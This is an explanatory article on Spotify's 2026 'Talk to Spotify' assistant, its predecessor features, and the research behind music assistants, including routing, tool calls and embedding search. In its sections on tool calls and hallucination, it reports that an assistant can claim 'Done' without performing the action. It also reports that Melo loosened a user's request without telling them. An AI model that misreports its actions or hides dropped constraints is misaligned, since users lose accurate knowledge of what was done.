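# Talk to Spotify: the conversational AI that plays music and answers questions about it

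## What Spotify launched in July 2026

Talk to Spotify is a conversational feature in the mobile app of Spotify, the Stockholm-based audio streaming company. A subscriber types or speaks an ordinary sentence, and the app plays something, carries out a command or answers a question. Spotify began releasing it on Tuesday 14 July 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify Premium users can now ‘talk to’ the app to choose music*. It is a beta, a public version that Spotify still expects to change, and only subscribers to Premium, the paid tier, can get it. At the end of March 2026, Spotify had 761 million monthly users and 293 million Premium subscribers.

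Streaming services have long offered two main ways to find something to play: search, which works for listeners who can name the song or artist, and recommendations, which work for those content with whatever the service picks. Neither is much use to someone who wants a livelier version of the current mix, and neither answers questions. Talk to Spotify is meant for those cases. Spotify had been working towards it, one feature at a time, since at least 2021.

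### Where a conversation starts

Listeners can use Talk to Spotify from two places in the app. Home, the opening screen, has a text field with a microphone button below the shortcuts. The Now Playing view, which shows what is currently playing, has a similar field further down. According to Spotify's support page, a listener taps or holds the microphone, speaks, and then either taps send or pauses, in which case the app sends the request automatically. Listeners can turn spoken replies on or off with one tap.

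In Spotify's preview video, the text box reads "Ask for some music" or "Talk to Spotify", according to a CNET report that also appears in APH Networks' *Spotify Now Lets You Ask AI Questions in Its Mobile App*. When CNET tried the feature, a warning came up first: "You're about to talk to AI, which can make mistakes. Don't share sensitive data." The feature answers questions about people's private listening, but Spotify already holds that record, so the warning about sensitive data presumably concerns whatever else people might type or say.

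Android Authority's *Spotify is putting a conversational chatbot right inside its app* (2026) calls the feature a "chatbot". The term fits the text box, but many requests result in audio rather than text.

### Four kinds of request

Spotify's launch announcement, *Just Say the Word*, contains about a dozen example prompts. They fall into four kinds, based on what the listener gets back.

**Choosing and steering what plays.** Spotify's first example is "Play some artists I haven't heard before." The listener then adjusts the result with "Add some Bad Bunny", followed by "just his recent stuff" or "make it more upbeat". These follow-ups depend on context, since "his" refers to Bad Bunny and "more upbeat" means more upbeat than the songs already playing.

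Talk to Spotify can control the app. A listener can say "add this to my queue", or ask it to save a song or follow an artist. According to the support page, it can also set a sleep timer, start a private session, skip a track on the kitchen speaker, turn the volume down in the bedroom, or play Discover Weekly (a personal playlist that Spotify renews each week) on a laptop.

Spotify lists these commands under the same heading as choosing music, but the two are worth separating because their success is judged differently. Whether the app saved a song is a matter of fact, while whether a song is "more upbeat" is partly a matter of opinion.

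**Asking about what is playing.** Spotify's main example is "What is the inspiration behind Dua Lipa's Radical Optimism?", but users can also ask simpler questions such as "When was this album released?" and "What genre is this?" For podcasts and audiobooks, Spotify suggests asking which other shows a guest has appeared on, or what else an author has written. A streaming service already stores every album's release date, but the artist may have discussed the inspiration behind a record only in interviews, perhaps differently each time. According to The Decoder's *Spotify bets Premium subscribers want to chat with their music player*, Spotify also says the feature can handle general-knowledge questions such as "When was the Odyssey written?"

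**Asking about one's own listening.** The announcement's example is "When did I first listen to this song?" Another is "What genres have I been into recently?" Spotify's support page adds "How many times have I played this song?", and the preview video has a similar question about all of Bad Bunny's music. To answer the first question, Spotify needs one date from the listener's record, and for the counts it needs a tally. For the genre question, it has to decide what "recently" means and what counts as being into a genre.

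Some requests belong to more than one kind. "Play songs I listened to in 2024 but not 2025", another example from the support page, is both a question about the listener's history and a request to play music. To get it right, the assistant has to find the songs played in 2024, remove any also played in 2025, and play the rest. A listener would have trouble noticing a mistake, because a few wrong songs wouldn't stand out in the queue.

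### Who can use it

At launch, Spotify limited the feature to Premium subscribers aged 18 and over in the United States, Ireland and Sweden, on iPhones and Android phones, in English. The rollout was gradual, so eligible subscribers might not see the text box for a while. Users have to write or speak in English, but they can ask for music in other languages. Spotify's example features Bad Bunny, who sings mostly in Spanish.

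Little seems to have changed since. On 25 October 2026, Spotify's support page still labelled the feature a beta and restricted it to Premium listeners aged 18 and older. Because the page did not list countries, Spotify could have added some without announcing them. But it does not appear to have announced any new market by early December 2026, so the feature is probably still available only in the three launch countries.

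Spotify's later audiobook announcement, *Plot Twist*, presents the same conversational feature to audiobook listeners in the same three countries. Its examples are harder than most of those from July. "What Scandinavian noir should I listen to for my upcoming trip to Sweden?" combines a genre with a reason for wanting it. "Where does the Cyclops first appear in The Odyssey?" asks for a place inside a book. Answering that requires the text, the recording, or what a language model has learned about Homer, because the title, author and publisher's blurb aren't enough. Spotify also says that a single session can move between music, podcasts and audiobooks.

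In the same announcement, Spotify introduced two other audiobook features in seven countries: the US, Canada, the UK, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand and Sweden. One builds a playlist of books from a written description, and the other recommends the next title when a listener finishes a book in a series. Spotify limited the conversational feature to three of those countries and gave no reason.

### The features that came before

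Before Talk to Spotify launched, most of its parts had appeared separately in Spotify's app. Each of those features lacked something that a later one added.

**"Hey Spotify" (April 2021).** This hands-free voice assistant started listening for a command when someone said its wake word, "Hey Spotify". The listener then asked for a particular song, artist or playlist, so they still had to know what they wanted to hear. iClarified's *Spotify Launches 'Hey Spotify' In-App Assistant* (2021) reported the launch on 7 April. The app could already search by voice, as Engadget's *Spotify rolls out its own hands-free voice assistant on iOS and Android* pointed out, so the main gain was that listeners didn't have to touch the phone.

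Spotify's AI DJ, launched in 2023, plays a continuous stream of songs chosen for the listener, without being asked for any, and talks between them in a synthetic voice. Spotify said at launch that its existing personalisation technology picked the music, and that its music editors used generative AI from OpenAI to help produce facts about songs and artists. It said the voice came from Sonantic, a speech company it had bought, and was modelled on a Spotify employee, Xavier "X" Jernigan. Listeners who disliked the current songs could tap a button for a different genre, artist or mood, but couldn't tell the DJ which one.

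**AI Playlist (April 2024).** Listeners could now type a description of the music they wanted, such as "sad music for painting dying flowers", and get a list of tracks to preview, prune and save. The Next Web's *Spotify’s new AI tool creates playlists for any setting or feeling* (2024) reported the launch on 8 April. Listeners could also revise the list with notes like "more pop" or "less upbeat", so the idea of refining a result by talking about it is at least two years older than Talk to Spotify. Spotify advised that prompts worked best when they combined genres, moods, artists or decades. Requests about anything other than music, such as current events or specific brands, produced nothing.

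**Requests to the DJ (2025).** The DJ began taking spoken requests in May 2025, according to IBTimes Australia's *Spotify's AI DJ Gets Nine New Voices and a Quiet Mode*. Listeners could hold down the button and ask for "some electronic beats for a midday run". At launch, Spotify warned that requests for podcasts or audiobooks would get no results. Spotify added typed requests and requests in Spanish later that year, as its *DJ evoluciona con solicitudes en español, peticiones por texto y recomendaciones personalizadas* reports. Typing had been among the features fans requested most on social media.

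**Prompted Playlist (December 2025).** This feature also turns a typed description into a playlist, but it draws on much more of the listener's past. The first test ran in New Zealand, and Android Central's *Spotify’s ‘Prompted Playlists’ lets you take more control of its algorithm* noted that it could use a subscriber's habits back to the first listen. Spotify's co-chief executive Gustav Söderström gave the example of asking for music from your top artists of the last five years, then adding "and feature deep cuts I haven't heard yet". A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, puts the playlist together, and the playlist can keep updating itself. Platformer's *How a new AI tool fixed my single biggest problem with Spotify* said this made it one of Spotify's best features in years. Spotify later extended the feature to podcasts and then to audiobooks.

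Talk to Spotify's question-answering feature also had a forerunner. In May 2026 Spotify released a tool that answers questions about podcast episodes, according to AI Productivity's *Spotify Launches AI Q&A and On-Demand Podcast Briefings for Premium Users*. Listeners could ask for a summary or about a particular segment, and the tool drew its answer from the episode's audio. Spotify released it to Premium subscribers in the US, Sweden and Ireland, the same three countries that got Talk to Spotify two months later.

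Spotify usually launches features in only a few countries. The DJ began in the US and Canada, AI Playlist in the UK and Australia, and Prompted Playlist in New Zealand alone. The DJ reached the UK and Ireland in May 2023 and 46 more markets that August, and by November 2026 it was in more than 95. The three-country beta is therefore weak evidence that Spotify doubts Talk to Spotify in particular.

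### How it differs from the DJ and Prompted Playlist

All three features remain in the app, and their abilities overlap. The DJ accepts "Surprise me with some indie tracks I've never heard before", which is close to the first example in the Talk to Spotify announcement. Talk to Spotify accepts "Make me a rainy Sunday morning playlist", which would have suited AI Playlist in 2024. Someone who only wants music that fits a description may choose between them out of habit. The features differ more clearly in what they return than in the requests they accept.

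| | AI DJ | Prompted Playlist | Talk to Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the listener does | Presses play; may tap for a change, or type or speak a request | Types a description | Types or speaks a request, a command or a question, then follows up |
| What comes back | A continuous stream of music, with spoken commentary | A playlist, which can refresh daily or weekly | Audio, an action in the app, or an answer |
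| What it covers | Music | Music, podcasts and audiobooks | Music, podcasts and audiobooks |

The DJ is for people who want someone else to choose the music. Spotify still recommends it on the Talk to Spotify support page to anyone looking for a "curated listening experience", and in November 2026 the company added nine new voices and a setting that removes most of the chatter. The DJ chooses what to tell listeners about the music and when. Talk to Spotify lets listeners ask their own questions, including ones nobody at Spotify prepared for.

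Prompted Playlist differs from Talk to Spotify mainly in how long its results are meant to last. It makes a playlist that the listener keeps and that can update itself daily or weekly without a new prompt. Talk to Spotify can also make playlists, but requests to it usually concern the next few minutes, such as changing the music, skipping a track or asking what song is playing.

The largest real addition seems to be answering specific questions about a person's own listening. Spotify had told people about their habits before, chiefly through Wrapped, its annual summary of each user's listening. In the 2024 edition, the DJ talked listeners through their year in music, and two AI podcast hosts, made with Google's NotebookLM software, discussed their top songs and artists. But Spotify chose the statistics in Wrapped, whereas users can now ask their own questions at any time, such as "When did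 I first listen to this song?"

### The parts of a music assistant

Music Business Worldwide noted that the launch announcement did not describe the technology, but Spotify has confirmed that it combines its own AI with models from several outside companies. The general design of such assistants is well known, and the exchange about Bad Bunny is enough to introduce the main parts.

When a listener says "Add some Bad Bunny" and then "just his recent stuff", a **large language model** interprets the words. Developers train such a model on enormous amounts of text, largely by having it predict what comes next, which enables it to interpret and write ordinary language. It can work out that "his" refers to Bad Bunny and that "recent" limits the release dates. It has also learned many facts about music, some of them wrong or out of date. It can't learn from training which song is playing on a particular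 phone right now or what the phone's owner played last March, so the app has to supply that information.

To find the songs, the assistant needs **catalogue metadata**, the stored facts about each item, such as title, artist, release date and genre. With these, it can handle "just his recent stuff" by filtering by artist and date. The same metadata is enough to answer "When was this album released?" "Make it more upbeat" is harder because a song has no agreed level of upbeatness, so a person or program has to estimate it.

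Bad Bunny has more recent songs than the listener needs, so a **recommender system** chooses which to play first. This software ranks items for a person, usually from that person's past behaviour and other people's. If many listeners who play one song also play another, the system ranks the second higher for a fan of the first. Streaming services relied on such systems long before they had chatbots, and the well-known Discover Weekly playlist comes from one. A traditional recommender can be very good at guessing what somebody will enjoy even if it can't process a sentence.

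A language model produces text, so it needs another program to put a song in a queue. It directs that program with a **tool call**, which is a structured instruction. For "add this to my queue", the model might write the action name "add to queue" and the current track's identifying code. Ordinary software then carries out the instruction and reports whether it worked. The model can search the catalogue or look something up in the listening history in the same way. Tool calls also make a new kind of error possible, because the model can write "Done, I've added it" without having made the call.

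That false "Done" is one form of **hallucination**, a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no source. A music assistant might recommend a song that does not exist, credit a real song to the wrong artist, or invent a story about how an album was made. Simple questions can trigger hallucinations too, although The Decoder expected them only from more complex ones. For example, a language model can't learn the answer to "When did I first listen to this song?" from its training text. Unless the assistant looks up the date in the listener's own record, any date it gives is a guess, even though it reads as smoothly as one it looked up.

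## Understanding a request and its follow-ups

### What Spotify has disclosed

Software has to turn the listener's sentence into instructions before the app can play or answer anything. Spotify has not published the architecture for this and has said little about how it works, beyond confirming that it uses a mix of in-house and outside models. It told TechCrunch that the choice of model depends on which works best for a given task, as Music Business Worldwide reported. Spotify doesn't name a provider in the launch announcement or on the support page.

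"Depending on the task" could describe two arrangements. Spotify's engineers may have assigned each job to a model in advance, such as one for transcribing speech and another for answering questions about albums. Or a program may sort each incoming request and send it to whichever model suits it.

Other Spotify products offer some hints about how Talk to Spotify handles requests. Studio by Spotify Labs, a separate app, can control playback, create playlists and search the catalogue. Spotify calls these abilities "skills" and says Studio works out which one a request needs. It also says that an outside AI provider processes the messages and does not train its models on them. Spotify seems happy to let other companies' models handle the language as long as it picks the audio. EconoTimes' *Spotify Aims to Handle Music Requests Routed Through AI Assistants* (2026) reports that co-chief executive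 Gustav Söderström outlined such a strategy on 22 October 2026, in which assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude pass on a listener's request and Spotify's systems choose what plays. Talk to Spotify may divide the work in the same way, but Spotify hasn't said so.

The published systems described from here on show ways of doing the job, not how Talk to Spotify does it.

### From speech to names

A spoken request first has to become text. Talk to Spotify sends the request automatically after a pause, which can cause minor mistakes. If someone says "Skip this track", hesitates and then adds "on the kitchen speaker", the app may already have sent the first half and skipped the song in their headphones instead of the one in the kitchen.

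Names are harder to transcribe than most words. A speech recogniser picks words that fit both the sound and what people usually say, so it tends to favour common ones. The Scottish band Chvrches pronounces its name "churches", and the producer deadmau5 is pronounced "dead mouse". Without a list of artists, a recogniser will probably write the ordinary words, and an exact search for them will miss the artist. Searching by sound or approximate spelling can repair some of these errors. Titles in other languages also make transcription harder, as when an English request includes Bad Bunny's Spanish title "Tití Me Preguntó".

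Even a perfect transcript can leave a name unclear, because many titles are ordinary words. *Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Muse Mix, a feature of the Chinese streaming service NetEase Cloud Music that makes playlists from typed descriptions. The paper gives the example of someone who types only "Africa", the title of a popular song by Toto. In the text that language models learn from, the word mostly means the continent, so a model may treat the request as unrelated to music. Melo's engineers kept seeing this kind of mistake after launch.

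Their remedy was to check each name before acting on it. A lookup service searches the catalogue for the name and returns the type of item it found, whether the item is available and roughly how popular it is. The model's prompt includes rules for weighing this evidence, such as flagging a short, ambiguous word instead of silently choosing one meaning. Ordinary code then blocks plans that match known mistakes. One such mistake involves requests that begin with a verb, such as "Play That Funky Music", where "Play" is part of the title but also sounds like a command.

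With no checks, the system misidentified 17.4% of the names in the test. Adding the lookup reduced that to 13.4%, then the prompt rules reduced it to 10.8%, and finally the code reduced it to 9.6%. By these figures the lookup helped most, with a drop of 4.0 percentage points compared with 2.6 for the prompt rules, although Wang and colleagues call the prompt rules the largest single contribution. The full set of checks added about 2.5 seconds to the median time for interpreting a request and 1.8 seconds to the time for planning a search.

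These error rates are probably well above those in everyday use. The 298 test queries all came from a Chinese music platform or imitated known problems there, and the team deliberately included many ambiguous names. Without the checks, most errors were empty results rather than confident choices of the wrong artist, and that pattern may carry over to everyday use better than the error rates do.

### Search, recommendation, answer or action

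Even after identifying a name correctly, the assistant still has to work out what the listener wants. "Play Radical Optimism" is a request for a known album, "Play something like Radical Optimism" for a recommendation, "What inspired Radical Optimism?" for an answer, and "Save Radical Optimism" for an action.

Spotify was dealing with part of this problem well before chatbots became common. Rosie Jones, then a researcher at the company, described its voice requests at a seminar recorded in *Conversational Search* (2020). Some contained an ambiguous name, some gave only a genre, and the vaguest were like "play something I like". Jones cited a study in which about a quarter of queries to assistants such as Google Home and Amazon Alexa were music searches.

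Search engines handle open-ended requests much less well than requests that name what to play, according to *Beyond Musical Descriptors* (2026). Open-ended requests describe music by genre, mood, occasion, instruments, period or place, and the system has to work out how each description relates to what the person wants. For example, if someone says "I'm sad, play something to cheer me up", a system that simply matched "sad" to a mood label would play sad music.

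Questions can be ambiguous too. Spotify suggests on its support page that users ask "Who are this artist's influences?" The literal answer is a list of names, but some people who ask would like to hear those artists. Answering in words and offering to play something is safer because it doesn't interrupt the current song.

*WeMusic-Agent* (2025) turns that preference into a scoring guide for conversational music systems. A system scores 1 to 3 out of 10 if it pushes a particular song, unasked, while the user is talking about the current track. It scores 4 to 6 if it suggests a song but asks before playing it, and 7 to 9 if it recommends one in response to a clear request. A dialogue with no recommendation scores 10. A system could therefore do very well on this scale by never recommending anything, so a developer would also need to score whether users got the music they asked for.

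Listeners may not notice when the app gets an action wrong. They can hear when it skips the wrong track, but not when it fails to start a private session. If it takes "I love this one" as an instruction to save the song, the listener may only discover this weeks later, when they find the song in their library. A short on-screen confirmation would reveal both mistakes, provided it reports what the software did and not just what the language model wrote.

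### Spotify's router for the search box

Spotify has published one system that decides where requests should go. Enrico Palumbo, Marcus Isaksson and colleagues at the company presented *You Say Search, I Say Recs* at a recommender-systems conference in September 2025 (abstract in ACM RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session*). They wanted to improve the ordinary search box, where people type requests such as "new releases for me". Traditional search matches words and meanings, so it might return a playlist called "New Releases". Recommender systems handle such requests better because the right answer is different for every listener.

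The team therefore put a **router** in front of the existing services. The router is a language model that interprets the query and sends it to the most suitable service. This can be one of Spotify's search and recommendation systems or a specialised sub-agent, a program that handles a particular kind of request. For "new releases for me", the router only has to recognise the type of request and pass it to a service that can look up both the releases and the listener's tastes.

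Palumbo and colleagues post-trained a language model to do this job, meaning they trained it further after it had learned language in general. Wang and colleagues, who consider this router the closest deployed system to their own, say the post-training was for speed. They also say the router works in a single step, picking from a fixed set of routes with no stage for inspecting the results and trying again.

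Spotify reported improvements of 115% for finding similar artists, 91% for new music releases and 15% for broad podcast searches. These percentages are hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't give the measure behind them or the starting levels. For example, doubling a 2% success rate would still leave 96% of searches failing. The abstract also doesn't separate offline scores from live results, although Wang and colleagues say that Spotify validated the router in large-scale A/B tests, which are live experiments that give randomly chosen users different versions.

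The pattern still makes sense. Requests such as "artists like this one" and "new releases for me" depend heavily on data about who plays what, which word matching ignores. For a broad search for podcasts about history, matching the word "history" already works fairly well, so a router can improve the results less.

Requests in a conversation are often fragments, unlike most search queries. A router can't interpret "just his recent stuff" unless it also receives the earlier turns or another program first rewrites the fragment as "recent songs by Bad Bunny".

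### A model that plans its own searches

A language model can do more than choose a route. Doh, Choi and Nam (2025), in *TalkPlay-Tools*, had one write a short search plan, specifying which tools to call, in what order and with what instructions. In simplified notation, each turn has three steps:

- **C = LLM(q, s, p).** From the new request q, the conversation so far s and the listener's profile p, the language model writes a list of tool calls, C.
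- **m = ToolEnv(C; D).** Ordinary software runs those calls on the music database D and returns a ranked list of tracks, m.
- **r = LLM(m, q, s, p).** The language model takes the tracks and the same background information and writes the reply, r.

Because the tracks come from the database, the system can't play a song the model made up. The model can still describe a real song wrongly in its reply.

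The model has six tools. One uses SQL, the standard language for querying databases, to filter tracks by stored facts such as release date and tempo. Another, BM25, looks for matching words in titles, artist names, albums, lyrics or tags. Three more use embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar things close together, to find tracks that match a description, resemble another track or suit a listener's taste. The last searches by Semantic ID, a short code computed from a track's content so that similar tracks have similar codes.

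In one example from the paper, a listener confirms that they were looking for Apparat, a German electronic artist, and asks for more of his tracks, "especially more instrumental or ambient ones". The model first calls BM25 to get 20 tracks by Apparat, then calls the description tool to rank them by how well they match "instrumental, ambient". The top result is "Tod", from a theatre soundtrack.

The order matters because each tool works on what the previous one returned. If the model had first retrieved the 20 most ambient tracks in the database, there might have been none by Apparat among them. The order it used could still leave out his best ambient track if he has more than 20 tracks, because they all match the name "Apparat" equally well.

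Doh and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 artificial conversations of eight turns each. They mainly measured how often the right track appeared in the first 1, 10 or 20 results. The tool-calling system put it first 2.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the same language model using only BM25 and 1.7% for BM25 alone. In the top 20, the tool-calling system was almost level with the language model using only BM25, at 11.1% and 11.0%. These figures are very low partly because many songs can suit a request, but the test counts only particular ones as right. Still, they give little reason to believe that the extra tools made the recommendations much better.

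Calls to the listener-taste tool worked on the first attempt 98.8% of the time, since the model mostly had to copy a user number from the profile. SQL calls worked only 27.4% of the time. The model made syntax errors, invented column names or searched for a term that the database stored under another name. SQL was also one of the tools it used most, and it is the natural tool for a request like "just his recent stuff", which needs a date filter.

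The system retried failed calls until it got a result, so a listener would have noticed a delay rather than an error message. The language model, Qwen3-4B, was also small, with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The leading models of late 2026 would surely write better SQL, but they would still need to know the names used in the database.

### One large model or several smaller ones

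A developer could also use one model both to interpret the request and to find the item. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (2026) takes this approach for music and talk audio. The model's search prompt contains the query, the listener's country, and codes for the artists, podcast episodes and audiobooks they like most. The model then outputs the Semantic ID of an item.

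When one program hands a request to another, either can lose part of it. A single model avoids some of that risk, but some routing is still necessary. The prompt also specifies whether to return an artist, an episode or an audiobook, so another part of the system, or the user, has to make that choice first.

Using one model can also simplify maintenance. *Powering Job Search at Scale* (2025) describes replacing several specialised models, each of which extracted details from job searches, with a single large language model. The change improved relevance in a live A/B test and made the system simpler and less work to run. The old models had been slow to adapt to new vocabulary, which would also be a problem for a music service because new artists and genre names appear constantly. A small model that is cheap per request may therefore still take a lot of engineers' time to maintain.

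The case against using a large model for everything is mostly about delay. Melo took a median of 26.0 seconds to finish a playlist, and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 52 seconds. A language model took 8.0 seconds to interpret the request, 8.2 to plan and 10.3 to write up the result, while running the searches took 0.04 seconds. This delay is too long for a command like skipping a song, but it is acceptable in Muse Mix because tracks appear before the whole playlist is ready. Wang and colleagues treat instant conversation as a different product.

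The team expects faster models to help and also suggests bypassing the language model for the most common requests. This would also save money, because each reasoning step requires another model call. Long prompts quickly made Melo's calls too expensive for the product, so the team gave each step only the information it needed and reused the parts of prompts that rarely changed.

More steps also mean more chances to go wrong. For example, if each of four steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time. Melo's first version let a language model alternate freely between reasoning and using tools, but its mistakes compounded and too few requests succeeded. The team switched to a fixed sequence of stages so it could trace a failure to a particular stage and fix it there.

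For a feature as broad as Talk to Spotify, a mixture of fast and slow methods seems best. "Turn the volume down in the bedroom" needs a fast path with little or no reasoning. A router can handle "new releases for me" in one step, while "play songs I listened to in 2024 but not 2025" justifies a slower plan. The system has to tell these requests apart quickly, which is difficult, and a mistake at that point misdirects every later step.

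### Four turns about Bad Bunny

Follow-ups add a different difficulty because the assistant has to keep track of which earlier instructions still apply. Spotify's announcement gives "just his recent stuff" and "make it more upbeat" as alternatives in its Bad Bunny example, but a listener could easily say both, making four requests in a row.

| The listener says | What should play now | A possible misreading | How the misreading sounds |
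|---|---|---|---|
| "Play some artists I haven't heard before" | Songs by artists new to the listener | Unheard songs by familiar artists | Familiar voices from the first song |
| "Add some Bad Bunny" | The same mix, plus Bad Bunny | Replace the mix with Bad Bunny | The new artists disappear |
| "Just his recent stuff" | The same mix, with only recent Bad Bunny songs | Remove older songs by everyone | Probably no different to the listener |
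| "Make it more upbeat" | A livelier version of that mix | Start again with popular upbeat songs | Hits the listener already knows |

The second request can contradict the first. If the listener has played Bad Bunny for years, no song can be both by him and by an artist they "haven't heard before". An assistant that treats every request as another filter then has nothing to play.

The word "add" resolves the conflict. The queue should contain songs by artists who are new to the listener *or* by Bad Bunny, so the assistant has to combine two sets of songs instead of narrowing one. Doh and colleagues' design would handle this poorly, because each tool narrows the previous tool's results. Melo runs its searches in parallel and merges the results, which suits "add" much better.

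The assistant could also go wrong in a less obvious way, by applying "haven't heard" to individual songs and adding only Bad Bunny tracks that the listener has never played. Some fans would be delighted, but others would wonder why none of his hits came on. Or the assistant could resolve the conflict by dropping the request for new artists, and the queue would gradually fill with old favourites. There is no conflict for someone who has never played Bad Bunny, so a developer who tested only on such listeners would miss the problem.

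"Just his recent stuff" is ambiguous in three ways. "His" most likely means Bad Bunny's, since he was the last artist mentioned, but if a song by another man is playing, the listener might mean him. "Recent" needs a cut-off date to settle whether an album like *Un Verano Sin Ti*, from 2022, still counts. "Just" could apply to the Bad Bunny songs or to the whole queue.

On the most natural reading, "his" limits "recent" to one artist, so the new artists' older songs can still play. If the assistant applies "recent" to everybody, the listener misses some good older music but is unlikely to notice, because they don't know the new artists or when the songs came out. If the assistant takes "just" to mean "play nothing else", the listener will notice within a song or two that the new artists have gone.

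Because "make it more upbeat" is a comparison, a fixed rule, such as playing only songs above a certain tempo, would change nothing if the songs were already that fast. How a system estimates upbeatness and ranks the candidates is a separate problem. What matters for the conversation is that the earlier instructions survive. Writing H for the artists the listener has heard, d for the cut-off date and u for the queue's previous level of upbeatness, the final request is for songs that meet these conditions:

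**(artist not in H, or artist is Bad Bunny and release date is d or later) and upbeatness above u**

Software can store the request in this form and update it at each turn, or it can give the language model the whole conversation each time and have it work out the current request again. Rereading the conversation is more flexible when a listener says something unexpected, like "actually, forget the date thing". A stored list is easier to check, since ordinary code can test every song's artist and release date against it before anything plays. Melo does some of both, using a language model to produce a structured list of names and constraints that later stages can use.

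After four turns, the assistant may also run short of songs, because there are far fewer recent upbeat tracks by Bad Bunny than upbeat tracks by unfamiliar artists. When Melo runs short, it tries again with a revised or looser request. In tests on its deliberately difficult queries, this rescued 59% of the sessions in which it happened. A manual check found that 23% of those rescued sessions had lost a core part of the request.

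In one case, a request for slow 1960s rock in Mongolian by female singers matched nothing. The second attempt dropped the decade, the language, the female singers and the slow tempo without telling the user, and produced a full playlist of Mongolian-flavoured rock. Wang and colleagues argue that this is more useful than an empty result, and for background music they may be right. But a Bad Bunny fan who asked for recent songs and got one from 2018 would think the assistant hadn't listened. The assistant could avoid this by saying that it found only four recent songs that were upbeat enough and added some older ones.

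## Finding tracks that fit the words and the listener

If a listener asks for "something dreamy for a late train ride", the assistant has to interpret the request and then choose a few dozen tracks from the catalogue. *Text2Playlist* (2025) reports that the search engine of Deezer, a French streaming service, covers more than 120 million tracks. Probably very few of them have a label that mentions trains.

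Developers have three main ways to find tracks that match a request. They can have a language model name songs it learned about in training and then look those songs up. They can turn the request and every track into lists of numbers and choose the tracks whose numbers are closest to the request's. Or they can train a model to output the catalogue codes of suitable tracks.

### Songs from the model's memory

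The quickest system to build prompts a general language model for a list of artists and titles, then searches the catalogue for each one. It needs no training data and works with any commercial model. It also uses information that a streaming service rarely stores with its tracks, such as which songs a film made famous or which bands critics compared to Cocteau Twins. That information is hard to replace when a request is about culture rather than sound.

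The model writes each title one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can produce a plausible title for a real dream-pop band even if the band never recorded it. If the catalogue search finds nothing, the software can drop the invented song, and the listener gets a shorter list. A near match is worse, because the wrong song plays. Real songs can also be confused. Nine Inch Nails and Johnny Cash both released "Hurt", and a search by title alone may pick either. The model also can't name songs released after its training data was collected, such as last Friday's releases.

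*WeMusic-Agent*, a Tencent project, addresses both invented songs and outdated knowledge. The team started with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it further on about 50 billion tokens of music text, including articles, encyclopedia entries, listeners' comments, playlists and song metadata. A second model, trained on high-quality samples, weighted each token so that copyright notices and adverts would count for less than a thoughtful review.

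Articles about music usually name a song and then describe it, so a model that learns to predict the next word gets good at describing a song from its name. But a listener looking for a song describes it and expects a name. Language models that learn to get from A to B often can't get from B to A, which researchers call the reversal curse. The Tencent team therefore generated training text in both directions.

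After the first stage of this training, the model still frequently made up song names. The team added a second stage with more text about individual songs, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded factual accuracy, relevance, variety and fit to the listener. A developer should check every title against the catalogue, however well trained the model is, because training on so much music text in the first stage didn't prevent made-up names.

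In the other half of the project, the team taught the model when to search instead of relying on memory. They ran requests through two versions of the model, one that answered directly and one that used music search tools. They kept the direct version's answers as training examples when it did well and substituted answers from the version with tools when it failed. The resulting model, WeMusic-Agent-M1, answers directly if a request falls within what it has learned and otherwise searches first, so listeners wait for a search only when the model needs one.

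The team reports significant improvements over existing models on real Chinese-language requests from Tencent's WeChat Listen service. Some of the specialised model's training text also came from WeChat, which gave it an advantage on this test. The design's main weakness seems to be new releases. A request for a famous singer's best ballads resembles many that the model can answer from memory, so it may keep answering from memory even after the singer releases a new album of ballads.

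### The nearest tracks

An embedding search compares lists of numbers rather than titles. If embeddings had just two numbers, one for how calm a track is and one for how electronic it sounds, "something dreamy" might be represented as (0.8, 0.6). The system would then return the tracks around that point. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, most of which have no meaning a person could put into words.

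Developers usually train such a system on descriptions paired with tracks that fit them. Training moves the embeddings of each description and its matching track closer together and pushes those of mismatched descriptions and tracks apart. The system can compute every track's embedding in advance, so when a request arrives it only has to embed that sentence and compare it with the stored tracks. This is much faster than having a large model write a playlist, and every result is a track that exists. The system can include a new song in searches as soon as it has analysed the song's audio.

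The basic version gives everyone who types the same words the same tracks. Melchiorre, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Just Ask for Music (JAM)*, add the listener. Their system, a joint project of Deezer, the advertising technology company Criteo and Austrian researchers, has an embedding u for the listener's long-term taste, q for the request and t for a track. Training adjusts all three so that, for a track that suits both the request and the person:

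**u + q ≈ t**

The system starts from the listener's taste and moves in a direction set by the request, so two people with different tastes who both ask for a "lonely night drive" get different songs. During training, the system compares each suitable track with four unsuitable ones and adjusts its numbers until the suitable track scores higher.

The track embedding combines information from the audio, the lyrics, and patterns in who plays what. One of these alone often isn't enough. For example, a system that has only the audio will struggle to find love songs, because the theme of love is mostly in the lyrics. In the most accurate version of JAM, how much each one counts depends on the request.

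The team built its data from one week of searches in March 2025, keeping those where the person explored the results and then listened to an editor-made playlist for more than ten minutes. This gave 112,337 combinations of a listener, a request and suitable tracks. Most queries were very short, often a single word like "sport", so the team had a language model expand each one into a request of up to 20 words, using the title and description of the playlist the person chose.

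The best version of JAM scored 0.311 for its first ten tracks on nDCG (a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right items are nearer the top). A system that used the request but not the listener's history scored 0.152, and one that used the history but not the request scored 0.110. The comparison probably favors the systems that use words, because some of those words came from the playlist that contained the right answers.

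One version of JAM scored below a system that used no information about the listener, although Melchiorre and colleagues write that every version beat the alternatives. The exception used only one kind of information about the tracks for each request and scored 0.128. Using both the request's words and the listener's taste wasn't enough to beat the system without listener information when JAM discarded most of what it had about the tracks.

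Embeddings handle exact conditions poorly. The request "dreamy songs without vocals" contains the word "vocals", so its embedding can easily be close to those of songs with prominent singing. A date condition such as "after 2024" is a strict cutoff, but closeness between embeddings is a matter of degree, so a track from 2023 that fits the request in every other way will still be very close to it.

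*GD-Retriever* (2025) offers one way to handle "not" in a request. It uses a diffusion model, the type of AI best known for generating images, to generate the point where the search starts. A second, negative prompt can steer that point away from what the listener doesn't want. On music data similar to its training data, the system outperformed the embedding models it learned from, but less similar data remained a challenge.

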